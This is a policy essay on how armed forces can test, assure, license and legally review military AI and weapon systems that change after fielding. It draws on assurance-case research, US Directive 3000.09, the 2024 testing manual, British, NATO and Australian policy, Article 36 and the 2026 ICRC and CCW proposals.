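Ukrainian forces have had to judge equipment while a capable opponent was trying to defeat it. The Excalibur shell is a useful case because the figures come from its users and an outside analyst, not its maker. If its hit rate fell from 70 to 6 per cent in six weeks, as Daniel Patt told Congress, gunners needed about 1.4 shells per hit at the start and about 17 at the end. Troops would have had to bring the extra shells forward, and gun crews would have had to spend longer firing from positions the Russians could attack.

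The two figures don't show how the hit rate fell between them. If it fell by the same proportion every week, it halved about every 12 days. A four-week trial that began with the first shot would then have given an average hit rate of 34 per cent, although the rate had dropped to 14 per cent by the end of the trial. According to the confidential Ukrainian assessments, the rate fell over months, which would make the same trial less misleading. In either case, anyone who judges utility in a contest like this should report the latest figures separately from the average.

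Experience with Excalibur, a shell, may not carry over to drone software, which engineers can change much faster. In 2022, volunteer teams took only days to retrain the recognition software on small Ukrainian drones after the soldiers who flew them had, in effect, decided that it was no longer good enough. That time measures how fast the teams responded. To judge the patch, an army would also need the rate at which the drones found real vehicles before and after it.

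Claims about the war often come without such rates. Miller writes in passing that the war has shown the "asymmetric impact" autonomous systems can have against older equipment. That may well be true, but without a rate, a commander cannot compare it with the performance of the drones she already has.

A manufacturer's figures can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a company advertises guidance software that hits the target 80 per cent of the time. A unit launches 100 drones, jamming and breakdowns stop 50 of them, and 40 of the rest hit. The company's figure is right, because the software guides only the drones that get close enough to attack, but the unit's success rate is 40 per cent. If jamming improves and only 20 of 100 drones get through, 16 will hit, so the unit's success rate falls to 16 per cent while the company can still advertise 80. An army should therefore ask for hits per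 drone launched, and for when and where the drones flew.

### Is combat the best test?

Combat can reveal things about a system that a test range cannot. The enemy does whatever he thinks will work, including things no tester has imagined. Combat also combines conditions that tests tend to separate, such as tired crews, missing spare parts and bad weather. The US Navy learned from its engagements in the Red Sea. Miller also accepts that many lessons and updates can come from the field, but notes that this works only if operators can already use the system.

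Combat gives a selective record of how well a system works. Suppose 100 patrols rely on a recogniser that fails on ten of them, and half of those ten crews do not return. The surviving crews report five failures in 95 patrols, or about 5 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Commanders also tend to send a system they distrust on easier missions, which can make it look better than it is. Units in combat may have no recorders, as was the case for the American Patriot batteries in the Gulf War, so some evidence is never collected.

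Nobody can repeat a battle with the old version of a system to see what would have happened. In the Red Sea, the Navy changed its tactics and its software during the same months, and the Houthis may have changed their methods too. If the ships shot down more missiles, any of these changes could have been the cause. Rear Admiral Marks may have had replays or simulations that isolated the software's effect, but the engagements alone could not have isolated it.

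The strongest objection is that the test can harm people other than those running it. With separate cases for each version, it takes about 790 uses of each to reliably detect a fall of 5 percentage points in the success rate. If the new version is that much worse, its crews will suffer about 40 more failures in those uses than they would have with the old one. On a range these failures would only be logged, but at the front any of them could lead to an ambush that the crew did not see coming or a strike on the lorry of a farmer who never agreed to take part in a trial.

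Combat therefore often exposes problems that nobody thought to test for, but it is a poor way to compare two versions of a system. An army can learn more from combat if it keeps the mission recordings for replay. It should still run replays and silent trials before crews rely on a new version, because a bad result at that stage only causes a delay.

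## Keeping the assurance case up to date

Replays and silent trials show how one version of a recogniser performed. Before relying on these results, a commander needs to know how they relate to her mission and whether they still apply after the next update. Engineers can explain this in the claims, evidence and argument of an assurance case, but someone has to revise the case whenever the system changes.

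### A small case for the recogniser

Engineers often draw assurance cases as diagrams, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, give the example of software for a heating system. The top claim is that the software is safe. It rests on claims that the control function is safe, that the monitoring function is safe, and that the two are independent. Simulations support the claim about control, tests support the one about monitoring, and a formal proof supports independence. Without independence, one fault could disable both the control function and the monitor that should catch its mistakes.

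The top claim in a case for the scout vehicles' recogniser might be that, in open country by day, it helps crews find enemy vehicles without unacceptable risk to themselves or anyone nearby. Three sub-claims support this claim. The last column shows what happens when engineers retrain the model to find trucks under camouflage nets.

| Sub-claim | Evidence from the old version | After retraining |
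|---|---|---|
| It finds at least 80% of the vehicle types on its list | It found 215 of 250 in a sealed test | Needs a new test |
| Crews can check every alert | Crews can check 20 alerts an hour, and it raised 12 | Fails, because it now raises 26 |
| The vehicle stays out of marked minefields, whatever the recogniser reports | The monitor and brakes passed 3,000 test stops without a failure | Survives, with one condition |

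The argument sets out why this evidence is enough. If the test cases resemble real patrols, finding 215 of 250 vehicles supports, with 95 per cent confidence, a true detection rate above about 82 per cent. The crews' checks prevent attacks on harmless objects, and separate braking software protects the vehicle if a false alert sends it the wrong way. The argument also depends on the recogniser having no other serious way to cause harm. If each alert were sent by radio and revealed the vehicle's position, the case would be incomplete even though all three sub-claims were true.

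After retraining, the 250 old results apply to weights that no vehicle uses any more, but a new test could restore that branch. Further testing will not help the branch about alerts, because the evidence about how fast crews work is still good and shows that the claim is now false. The army could raise the alert threshold, add people to check alerts, or accept that six an hour go unchecked and argue that this risk is tolerable. The minefield branch still holds if the new alerts do not send the vehicle onto steeper ground than the 3,000 stops covered.

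An assurance case can also lapse while the model stays the same. Kapusta and colleagues make assurance after fielding depend on the system staying within its defined scope, remaining effective and posing only acceptable risks. A crew that takes the recogniser into a town at night is using it outside the scope of this case, and the sealed test provides little evidence of how it will perform there.

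### Licensing a system as if it were a driver

Tate, Grier and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, proposed using assurance cases to license machines for particular tasks (*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, 2016). A driver's licence similarly covers certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes, and motorcycles and buses need separate licences. The authority issues it on evidence such as age, a driving course and a road test. This evidence shows that the driver is safe enough for the purpose, though not that she is safe beyond all doubt.

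A machine's licence would similarly name the missions, environments and ways of operating that the evidence supports. The licence holder would often be a team of people and machines. A drone might qualify under close human control long before it qualified to fly autonomously.

The licence would widen as evidence accumulated. Tate and colleagues describe a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight paths. High winds push it off course and make its speed estimates less accurate, so collisions are more likely near trees and buildings. Its first licence might therefore cover only light winds over flat ground. Later licences could add strong winds or obstacles, but not both until tests covered the combination. The force could field the drone as soon as the licensed tasks were useful enough, then use data from those flights to support a wider licence.

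If the system learns, it has to requalify through regression tests, held on a schedule, after particular events, or both. The new licence might permit more or less than the old one. If it permits less, engineers may be able to reset the system to its state when fielded. A growing mismatch between the system's decisions and an independent standard of good behaviour could also trigger a recall.

Tate and colleagues call the tool that makes this comparison a normative oracle. It contains a description of good and bad behaviour, a method for comparing the system's behaviour with that description, and a way of scoring the result. An oracle does not have to specify the best action in advance. For example, it is easy to recognise that a vehicle has got stuck, even when choosing a path across rough ground is hard.

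Engineers sometimes build such a check into the system itself, and then the check needs testing too. Tate and colleagues cite a fault in the Boeing 787. Developers built a check for misaligned data packets from the aircraft's transponder into the routine that dealt with those packets. They set no standard for the routine and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

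The comparison with drivers is limited because a short road test relies on what the examiner already knows about people. A driver who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will almost certainly stop for one in a blue coat, but an image recogniser that detects the first might miss the second. Narrow licences reduce this problem but require more testing. For example, five conditions with two settings each, such as day or night and calm or windy, make 32 combinations. Supporting a failure rate below 1 per cent in every combination would take about 9,600 trials in total, all without a failure.

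Tate and colleagues reported no trial of their scheme. They found little practical guidance on combining licences for parts into a licence for the whole, and warned that each change in requirements would mean licensing the modified system as well as making the change. They also judged that testing methods in 2016 were not good enough to support fielding autonomous systems that learn. The most useful part of the proposal is probably the narrow first licence, which a force could adopt without solving those problems.

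### Cases completed by software

Retesting takes time that a vehicle far from its operators may not have. Calinescu and colleagues developed a method, ENTRUST, for software that changes its own configuration while running. It has seven stages:

1. Engineers model the controller, the system it controls and the surroundings, leaving blanks for what they cannot know in advance.
2. They check the model of the controller, for example to show that it cannot get stuck.
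3. They fill in the parts of a standard assurance case that this evidence supports.
4. They assemble the controller from the checked models and reusable software.
5. They install the system and start it.
6. The controller measures what has changed, fills in the blanks in the models and chooses a new configuration.
7. Software adds the results to the assurance case and stores the new version.

The main example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors. It must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements in every 10 metres, and the sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. If several configurations meet both limits, the controller chooses between them with a formula that weighs energy against speed. If it finds no suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle must stop. The engineers could verify the stopping rule before launch because it doesn't depend on how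 well the sensors are working. They could get evidence for the other requirements only once the vehicle was running.

In one simulated mission, the vehicle was moving at 2.8 metres per second, with two sensors each taking four measurements a second. One sensor then slowed to one measurement a second. At that speed the vehicle would cover 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds, so the two sensors would have taken only about 18 measurements over that distance, too few even if all were accurate. The controller compared 147 combinations of speed and sensors, then replaced the slow sensor with one that took five measurements a second and increased the speed to 3.2 metres per second. The vehicle could then take about 28 measurements in 10 metres, so about 71 per cent of them needed to be accurate. The measurements used about 77 joules, which left enough energy for switching the sensors.

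These checks took less than 1.5 seconds. In 120 further simulated experiments, with three to six sensors and randomly chosen energy costs, the controller found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle. The method also worked on a prototype currency-trading service. But the vehicle existed only in a simulator, and Calinescu and colleagues assumed that it and its requirements were correct. Checking time grows exponentially with the size of the system. They consider the current version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations, whereas six sensors and the same 21 speeds would give 1,323.

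More fundamentally, the software can update only what the engineers modelled. The model treats each sensor's accuracy as dependent on the vehicle's speed. If silt fouled the sensors, they might keep measuring at the same rate but with only half the measurements accurate. The vehicle would then collect about 14 accurate measurements in 10 metres, but the newly completed case would still contain evidence that it was collecting at least 20.

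The method would not work directly for the scout recogniser, because no formula predicts how many trucks a new set of weights will miss. Software could still withdraw old evidence automatically if each test result carried the hash of the weights that produced it. When a vehicle installed different weights, the software could mark the result as out of date. People would then have to supply new evidence, but they could not overlook the need for it.

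### Making updates routine

The 2025 framework by Kapusta and colleagues relies mostly on people and procedures. Developers prepare a plan, establish assurance through repeated tests and improvements, and maintain that assurance after fielding. The plan must set out how staff will monitor the system, manage retraining and other changes to it, and handle incidents. They reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when they identify unexpected risks, and may return the programme to an earlier phase because of what they find.

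The framework also combines separate reviews in one assurance case. A security team might check a robot's software for known weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanics, and both might miss that a doctored image could make it swerve. A single argument about unsafe movement would give them a reason to check for this. But Kapusta and colleagues leave each programme to set its own pass marks and assign responsibilities, so a programme could follow every step and still accept weak evidence.

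*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, puts more emphasis on the pace of change. It points out that armed forces buy platforms over decades, while the software aboard has to change within days or hours. The paper calls for continuous assurance throughout design and operation, with incremental certification between 2027 and 2029, followed by validation in real operational conditions by 2030. The institute has an interest in the plan because it offers itself as a partner, but it acknowledges that methods proven in civilian industries still need testing against an enemy.

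Zheng and colleagues treat the contracts between components as versioned items that change along with the model, its training data and the evidence from use. For example, the recogniser's contract might require a minimum level of light. If engineers retrained the recogniser on night images, they would issue a new version of the contract and could find every part of the assurance case that relied on the old one.

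| Proposal | What people or software update | When | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tate and colleagues | Permitted missions and conditions | On a schedule or after an event | None reported |
| ENTRUST | Evidence for each requirement | After each reconfiguration | Two prototypes, with simulated changes |
| Kapusta and colleagues | Any part of the case or plan | At intervals, after major changes or when new risks appear | None reported |
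| Zheng and colleagues | Contracts between components | When the model, data or operating conditions change | A research agenda |

These proposals are largely compatible. The depot could follow a written plan for retraining, let software handle settings changes whose effects it can calculate, and give crews a licence that lists the permitted conditions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that certifying a system over its whole life remains a research problem.

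### Narrower claims for agents

Claims about an agent that keeps notes and chooses its own tools are harder to support than claims about a recogniser. Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken all eight assumptions behind established tests, and conclude that public evidence does not support broad claims about how such a system behaves. They think four narrower claims could be supported as the methods mature.

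An agent can be restricted to a bounded mission. Developers of self-driving cars declare the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car, then measure how much of that range their tests cover. A navy could similarly limit an agent to maintaining the shared picture of surface ships in a given area, with no authority to give orders. Road types and weather are relatively easy to list in advance, but military conditions are harder to list because an enemy can change them.

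Another claim in the assurance case concerns the steps an agent takes. Testers have to check these as well as the result, because an agent can give the right final answer after using the wrong tool, doing things in the wrong order or deleting something it can't restore. They can write rules about the sequence, such as requiring a check of the identification signal before any vessel is labelled. These rules work however the agent words its report, and software can apply them to thousands of runs. Open-ended judgement is harder to grade, and AI graders can't yet do it reliably. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no AI grader did well on every type of task, and research in which rewording the instructions changed the grades even when the meaning stayed the same.

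Executable constraints support a claim about what the agent cannot do. Software checks each action the model proposes before it is sent to a tool as a command, and blocks any action that breaks a rule. Engineers can verify the rules before deployment, so each check in use is only a quick comparison. The rules must be specific enough for software to enforce, so "Never delete a radar observation without an officer's approval" would work, but "Keep the picture accurate" is too vague.

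The remaining claim is that variation between runs stays within measured limits. A high average success rate can hide severe instability on particular tasks. An agent that always succeeds at 19 tasks and succeeds half the time at a twentieth has an average success rate of 97.5 per cent, but if the twentieth task is recognising an incoming attack, the agent will miss about half of attacks. Measuring this variation also matters when comparing designs. Richard and colleagues report a finding that the claimed effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

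Even if all four claims hold for one agent, they may not hold for a team. Richard and colleagues quote the warning that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Adding an agent should therefore reopen the assurance case for the whole team, even if the new agent has passed its own tests.

### Expiry conditions and owners

Richard and colleagues propose that where testers cannot produce evidence, the remaining uncertainty should have a named owner and defined expiry conditions. They treat fielding as an ongoing decision. They also suggest setting rules for which evidence remains valid after a declared update, and accrediting the system again when its behaviour changes by more than a set amount.

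They do not set out a format, but an entry for the task group's agent could be short. The evidence from its March test might be valid for 60 days. It would expire sooner if engineers changed the model or connected a new tool, or if the agent's outputs differed from those of its frozen twin on more than 5 per cent of sampled inputs. The entry would name the officer who must order a new test or restrict the agent's use when the evidence expires. National rules may determine who can hold that role.

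These numbers are hard to choose. A primary unresolved issue, according to Richard and colleagues, is how much change, and of what kind, should lead to retesting, a return to an older version or retirement. The 60 days and 5 per cent above are guesses. If a case contained 20 pieces of evidence and each stayed valid for 60 days, staff would have to renew one every three days on average. Longer periods would reduce this work but leave more time for the agent's memory to change unnoticed.

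Evidence should expire on an event rather than a date when staff can see the event, such as the introduction of a new model. An expiry date is a useful backstop for undeclared changes in the system's memory. Either is better than no expiry, which leaves evidence in the case until somebody happens to question it.

### Weaknesses of assurance cases

A standard quoted by Calinescu and colleagues requires an assurance case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". An argument can be compelling without being valid. Its writers usually want the system accepted, so they may choose favourable tests or leave out an awkward branch of the argument. Calinescu and colleagues claim strong evidence that ENTRUST generates valid cases, but they assessed this themselves and had not yet gathered the industrial evidence needed to approach a regulator.

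Length can also make a case look stronger than it is. Suppose the top claim needs all of 20 sub-claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each, with independent doubts about them. The chance that all 20 are true is about 36 per cent. If she is 99 per cent sure of each, it is about 82 per cent. Each extra sub-claim that the top claim needs adds doubt.

Defenders can reply that a pile of test reports has the same weaknesses but makes them harder to see. When the argument is explicit, a critic can point to a failed step or a missing branch. Kapusta and colleagues also require developers to decide, before the main assessments begin, how people will review and accept the case, which makes it harder to lower the standard after a bad result. An army could go further by paying independent reviewers to look for evidence against each claim. This reply is convincing only if the reviewers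 have the time and authority to reject a case.

Crews in the field have even less time. In the main simulation of the underwater vehicle, the controller changed the configuration six times in 35 minutes, and each change produced a new version of the assurance case. The vehicle has only four requirements, yet Calinescu and colleagues left the details of two of them out of the published diagram for lack of space. A case for a warship would be far larger. Software can highlight the changed branches, which helps an engineer ashore, but an officer on watch needs a summary closer to a licence, which lists the permitted tasks, the conditions and any expired evidence. Somebody has to check that this summary keeps the important warnings.

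It is much less clear whether assurance cases improve outcomes. Tate and colleagues report that software specialists began moving towards them because checks on the development process alone seemed inadequate for complex systems in aviation, medicine and civil engineering. In 2007, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended the approach for critical systems. Calinescu and colleagues say that cases are becoming mandatory for safety-critical software, and give examples from nuclear energy, air traffic control and defence. This is evidence that regulators and engineers find them useful, but it doesn't show that systems with a case fail less often than similar systems without one. The ENTRUST experiments compared an adaptive vehicle with a fixed one, so the improvement they measured came from the adaptation, not the assurance case.

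An army could cheaply test whether an assurance case helps reviewers find faults. It could plant known faults in the records of several updates, give one group of reviewers only the test reports and another group the same reports with an assurance case, and compare how many faults each group finds.

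## National rules and legal review when a fielded weapon changes

An assurance case can show that an update has invalidated part of the evidence for a weapon, but only military regulations or international law can oblige anyone to stop using the weapon. Military regulations set the tests and approvals that a changed weapon needs, and international law requires many states to check that they could use a new weapon lawfully.

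### The American directive

The main American regulation is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Selecting a specific group means picking out, for example, one formation of tanks rather than any tank of a certain model.

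What the directive requires depends on these categories:

| System | Category | Tests after a change | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout vehicle without weapons | Outside the directive | Not under this directive | No |
| Agent that maintains a task group's shared picture | Outside, unless it is part of a weapon system | Not under this directive | No |
| Armed vehicle whose crew selects each target | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
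| Ship's defences that fire at incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous, but exempt from senior approval | Yes | No |
| Armed vehicle that selects its own targets | Autonomous | Yes | Before development and before fielding |

The directive does not cover the unarmed scout vehicle or the agent, even though their mistakes could lead someone else to fire at the wrong object.

An update can also move a weapon from one category to another. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if its crew's tactics make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. Suppose an update doubles the width and height of that view, quadrupling its area. If the view used to contain an average of 0.05 unselected vehicles, it now contains 0.2, and the chance that it contains at least one rises from about 5 per cent to 18 per cent. The crew would need new tactics,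 or the missile might no longer qualify as semi-autonomous.

After a weapon's initial operational tests, the services must test any further change to check that it has not degraded critical safety features. This duty applies however the Pentagon bought the weapon, including through a fast-track programme, and whether or not DOT&E, the test office, oversees it. It covers only critical safety features, so retraining that made an armed vehicle miss twice as many tanks could still pass. The directive also requires weapons to work as expected against an adaptive enemy, but it sets no pass mark for this.

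### New operating states

Tests after a change must identify any new operating states. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". DOT&E can then order tests tailored to each new or revised state. If a change affects how the system moves between states, the whole system may have to repeat operational testing.

An armed vehicle might have four states, with these permitted moves between them:

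| From | To safe | To search | To track | To fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | Yes | No | No |
| Search | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Track | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Fire | Yes | Yes | No | – |

Suppose an update lets the vehicle go straight from search to fire, so that it can hit targets that appear only briefly. The update changes only one cell in the table and adds no new state. But the vehicle no longer has to track a target before firing, and an operator may have relied on the tracking time to intervene. Testing the whole system again would be sensible.

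Retraining the recogniser does not change the table. The vehicle still goes from search to track to fire, but for different objects. On a narrow reading, retraining therefore creates no new operating state and needs no tailored test, only the general check on safety features. On a broad reading, the weights are a vector that reflects the system's status. A vehicle that learned from each alert would then enter a new state every time, and testers could never keep up. The directive's terms fit a learned model poorly because they suit software with a few states that engineers designed.

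### Monitoring and quick repairs

Some changes involve no update, so the service that owns a weapon must also monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. Before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, they must verify that someone will watch for changes in the environment, the data the weapon receives and the way people use it. Under such a rule, better Russian jamming would have been a reason to test the Excalibur shell again. But this monitoring is meant to prevent unintended engagements and interference by outsiders, so it might not prompt any action if a weapon became useless without becoming dangerous.

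The directive requires tests of a weapon with AI to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. Senior officials can approve the weapon for fielding only after they verify that someone has demonstrated reprogramming fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in service.

The directive does not specify a number of hours for this demonstration, and a repair requires delivering a correction as well as producing it quickly. In 1991 the Army released corrected Patriot software five days after receiving the Israeli data, but the software took another ten days to reach Dhahran. A useful demonstration would therefore run until the last unit had installed the correction. It would also include the regression tests, since a team can always shorten a repair by skipping them.

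### When a variant needs fresh approval

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition joins them for the second.

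A modified version needs both approvals again if it differs substantially from the approved weapon in any of five respects, and the difference takes it outside the scope of the earlier approval:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that the enemy is expected to use

The directive does not define "substantially", so whether a changed weapon needs new approval depends largely on how broad the first approval was. A version retrained to find trucks at night would need to go back to the officials if they had approved attacks on two tank models in open country by day, but might not if they had approved attacks on military vehicles in Europe. Services therefore have a reason to ask for broad approval, and the officials should ask for evidence covering the full range of uses it would allow.

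A weapon that has not changed is not a modified version, even if the enemy has found a new way to defeat it. On a literal reading, the list above then does not apply, and only the monitoring duty does. It is less clear how the directive treats a weapon that learns in the field, because the three officials decide before development and before fielding, and a fielded weapon has already passed both points when its weights change. A cautious service could submit the learned version as a variant, or ask the officials at the outset to approve the learning process within stated limits, though the directive prescribes neither.

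In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals. The waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing or the services' duty to arrange legal reviews. An urgent update could therefore proceed without the three officials' approval, but someone would still have to check its safety features.

The definitions that all this depends on have become controversial. In July 2026, as the Pentagon was pushing to put more AI into its weapons, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and favoured updating the definitions. Any update would be more useful for weapons that change after fielding if it also settled whether new model weights amount to a new operating state.

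### The 2024 testing manual

The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 gives operational testers more detailed instructions for systems with AI. Before fielding, programme managers must decide which later events will trigger new operational tests. Test plans must state when, how and how often the model is trained, including during the tests, and which regression tests follow. Testers must also relate changes in performance to earlier results, help detect data drift, and support a means of returning to a previous version or a safer mode.

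The manual requires a sealed test set, which testers add to over time. Testers are also supposed to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the developer's configuration records, training data and trained models. Without those terms, the army could be unable to investigate why an update had made its vehicles perform worse.

Another provision requires testers to consider the effects of compression when the same model goes onto different platforms. Engineers often compress a model to fit a smaller processor, and this can change some of its answers. A recogniser that passed its tests on a large vehicle may therefore need further tests before it is used on a small drone, even if the records for both versions list the same training run.

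The manual leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it concentrates on supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers during training, as they do for the scout recogniser. It does not cover a dogfighting agent trained by trial and error. The Pentagon promised to extend the manual to the excluded types later.

Directive 3000.09 has no exception for reinforcement learning, so despite the exclusion, an armed dogfighting agent would still need realistic tests and, if it selected its own targets, senior approval. Its testers would have to devise more of the procedure themselves. The exclusion matters more for an agent that supplies information to a weapon's crew, because the directive may not cover that agent either.

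### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dates from November 2024. It applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence, not just in weapons, so a British version of the unarmed scout vehicle would fall under it. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and project teams assess ethical, legal and safety risks throughout a system's life. The policy relies more on named responsibilities and risk assessments than on a list of changes that require fresh approval. This suits gradual changes that nobody thought to list, but it leaves more to the judgement of the people responsible.

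NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, include testing and assurance throughout a system's life. The Pentagon's ethical principles, which Directive 3000.09 reproduces, contain a very similar commitment. NATO lets each member decide which updates its forces may use. Allied ships could therefore sail together with different versions of the same software if one government had approved an update that another was still testing.

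In 2019 Australia told the UN that its approach was a "system of control" that extends from the design of a weapon to evaluation after its use. But West and colleagues found that Australian doctrine has no framework for changes made in theatre. Imported software adds to the difficulty because the engineers who update it and hold the test data may be in another country. This could be the case for the American Aegis system on Australia's destroyers. Even if the United States accepts an update, Australia must still meet its own legal duties.

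### When is a changed weapon a new weapon?

Legal review duties come mainly from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain and Australia are parties to the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it. However, US Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever a service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

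Article 36 prescribes no procedure for reviewing weapons and does not mention modifications. Fitting a different warhead probably makes a missile a new weapon, while repainting it does not. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews also covers existing weapons whose function has changed and weapons modified after an earlier review. A strict reading could extend this to every software patch. A more practical test is whether the change could alter the reviewers' conclusion.

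The answer can change while the usual measures improve. Suppose testers compare 100 simulated attacks by an armed vehicle before and after retraining:

| What the vehicle attacked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks | 90 | 95 |
| Burnt-out tanks | 10 | 1 |
| Civilian farm lorries | 0 | 4 |

The success rate has risen by 5 points, so an engineer might release the new version. A lawyer would want to stop the release, because the vehicle now attacks civilian property that it used to leave alone. If retraining had instead made the vehicle miss more tanks, it would have been a worse weapon but would have raised few new legal questions. An army therefore needs separate triggers for performance retests and legal reviews.

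A change of place can matter as much as a change of software. A review might find the vehicle lawful in open country, where it would meet few civilians, without reaching any conclusion about towns. That finding does not cover using the vehicle in a town, even though moving it there does not make it a new weapon. Somebody has to extend the review to towns before the commander can rely on it there.

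### Reviewing a weapon that learns in place

*Legal Reviews of In Situ Learning in Autonomous Weapons* (McFarland and Assaad, 2023) examines weapons that keep learning by themselves after deployment. Such a weapon may come to behave differently from the one the lawyers reviewed, without any engineer submitting the change for review.

A state could treat every learned version as a new weapon. Forty vehicles learning separately could produce 3,600 versions in 90 days. If one team of lawyers and testers needed a week for each version, the reviews would take 69 years. In practice this rule would prohibit learning in the field, and a state that wants that result could ban it openly.

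Alternatively, lawyers could review the learning process and its limits before deployment. This works for the adaptive guided bomb because its designers set the rule for changing its gains, and the changes do not lead it to choose a different target. Reviewers can therefore assess its whole range of behaviour in one review. They could do something similar for a drone that learns to fly in strong wind while fixed software keeps it inside an approved area.

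A recogniser that learns what to attack has no such limit. Engineers can cap how much each weight changes, but they cannot express "never learn to attack an ambulance" as a cap on the weights. A small change in the weights may be enough to push an ambulance's score across the alert threshold. Learning only between releases is safer here too, because it leaves time for any legal review the tests show is needed.

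In work for the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, Jonathan Kwik proposes iterative assessment, in which reviewers return to a military AI system throughout its life. The approach is appealing because Article 36 obliges states to review weapons but sets no timetable, so a state may repeat a review. If a weapon changes every week, it is difficult to design repeat reviews that require little work but are more than a formality.

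The first review could list the facts its conclusion depended on, such as the permitted targets, the permitted places and the error rate on protected objects. Software and testers would check those facts at each release, and lawyers would review the weapon again if any had changed. Perhaps five of 52 weekly releases would need their attention. The checks would need to compare each release with the version the lawyers originally examined. Otherwise, small rises in errors on civilian lorries could add up unnoticed.

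The American rules and Article 36 would then apply to different changes in different ways. Suppose an armed vehicle has approval to select and attack tanks in open country:

| Change | New senior approval in the US | New legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain it on the same tanks in snow | Probably not, if the approval covers winter | Only if errors on protected objects change |
| Engineers add supply trucks to its targets | Yes, unless the approval covered trucks | Yes |
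| Engineers adapt it for use in towns | Yes, unless the approval covered towns | Yes |
| The enemy starts to jam it, and nobody modifies it | Not on a literal reading | Perhaps, if jamming changes what it hits |
| It learns new targets from its own attacks | Unclear | Yes, unless reviewers had covered this learning |

The case in the last row carries the most legal risk, and officials get the least warning of it. An approval for an autonomous weapon should therefore state whether the weapon may learn in use and, if so, what it may learn.

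### Unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants new treaty rules for autonomous weapons. Unpredictable systems were the first item in the recommendations in its earlier position (ICRC, 2022). The ICRC (2026) now calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and on those that target people directly. It would restrict the rest by limiting their targets, the area and duration of their use, and their presence near civilians, and by requiring effective supervision and a means of deactivation.

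A weapon can learn and still be predictable in this sense. Nobody can list the exact gains a guided bomb will use as it falls, but its designers can predict where it will land to within a few metres, which is the effect that matters to people on the ground. The effects of a recogniser that updates itself in battle are harder to predict, because nobody has evidence of how often its new weights will lead it to attack the wrong target.

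When a fielded weapon has a known fault, engineers can correct it at a depot and test the correction before release, and the army can suspend the weapon while it waits. A supporter of learning weapons could argue that a ban on learning would leave such faults in place, and that people could die if a frozen recogniser confuses ambulances with trucks. That is a good argument for releasing corrections quickly, but not for letting weapons learn without a check.

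### The UN text and the November 2026 conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In July 2026 a group of government experts had a draft report containing a set of elements for future rules. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the parts of the draft relevant to weapons that change.

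Paragraph 32 of the draft would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. Paragraph 36 concerns human judgement and control. Paragraphs 38 and 39 cover the weapon's life cycle and would require testing in realistic and varied environments. The functions that identify, select and engage targets would have to be adequately predictable and reliable. The draft also includes related requirements for traceability and explainability. If these elements became law, an army that retrained a weapon's recogniser every week would need a way to show each week that the result was still predictable enough.

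The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiation but considered it too weak. It wanted a ban on targeting people and the return of an earlier provision that limited these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, and they can lose that status again. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying passengers.

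This restriction would remove much of the danger from drift. A tank normally remains a military object for as long as it exists, but farm lorries that carry ammunition one week may carry vegetables the next. If an army retrained its weapons to attack such lorries, the training would soon be out of date. The restriction has a military disadvantage, since an enemy could move all its ammunition in farm lorries, but people could still select those lorries as targets themselves.

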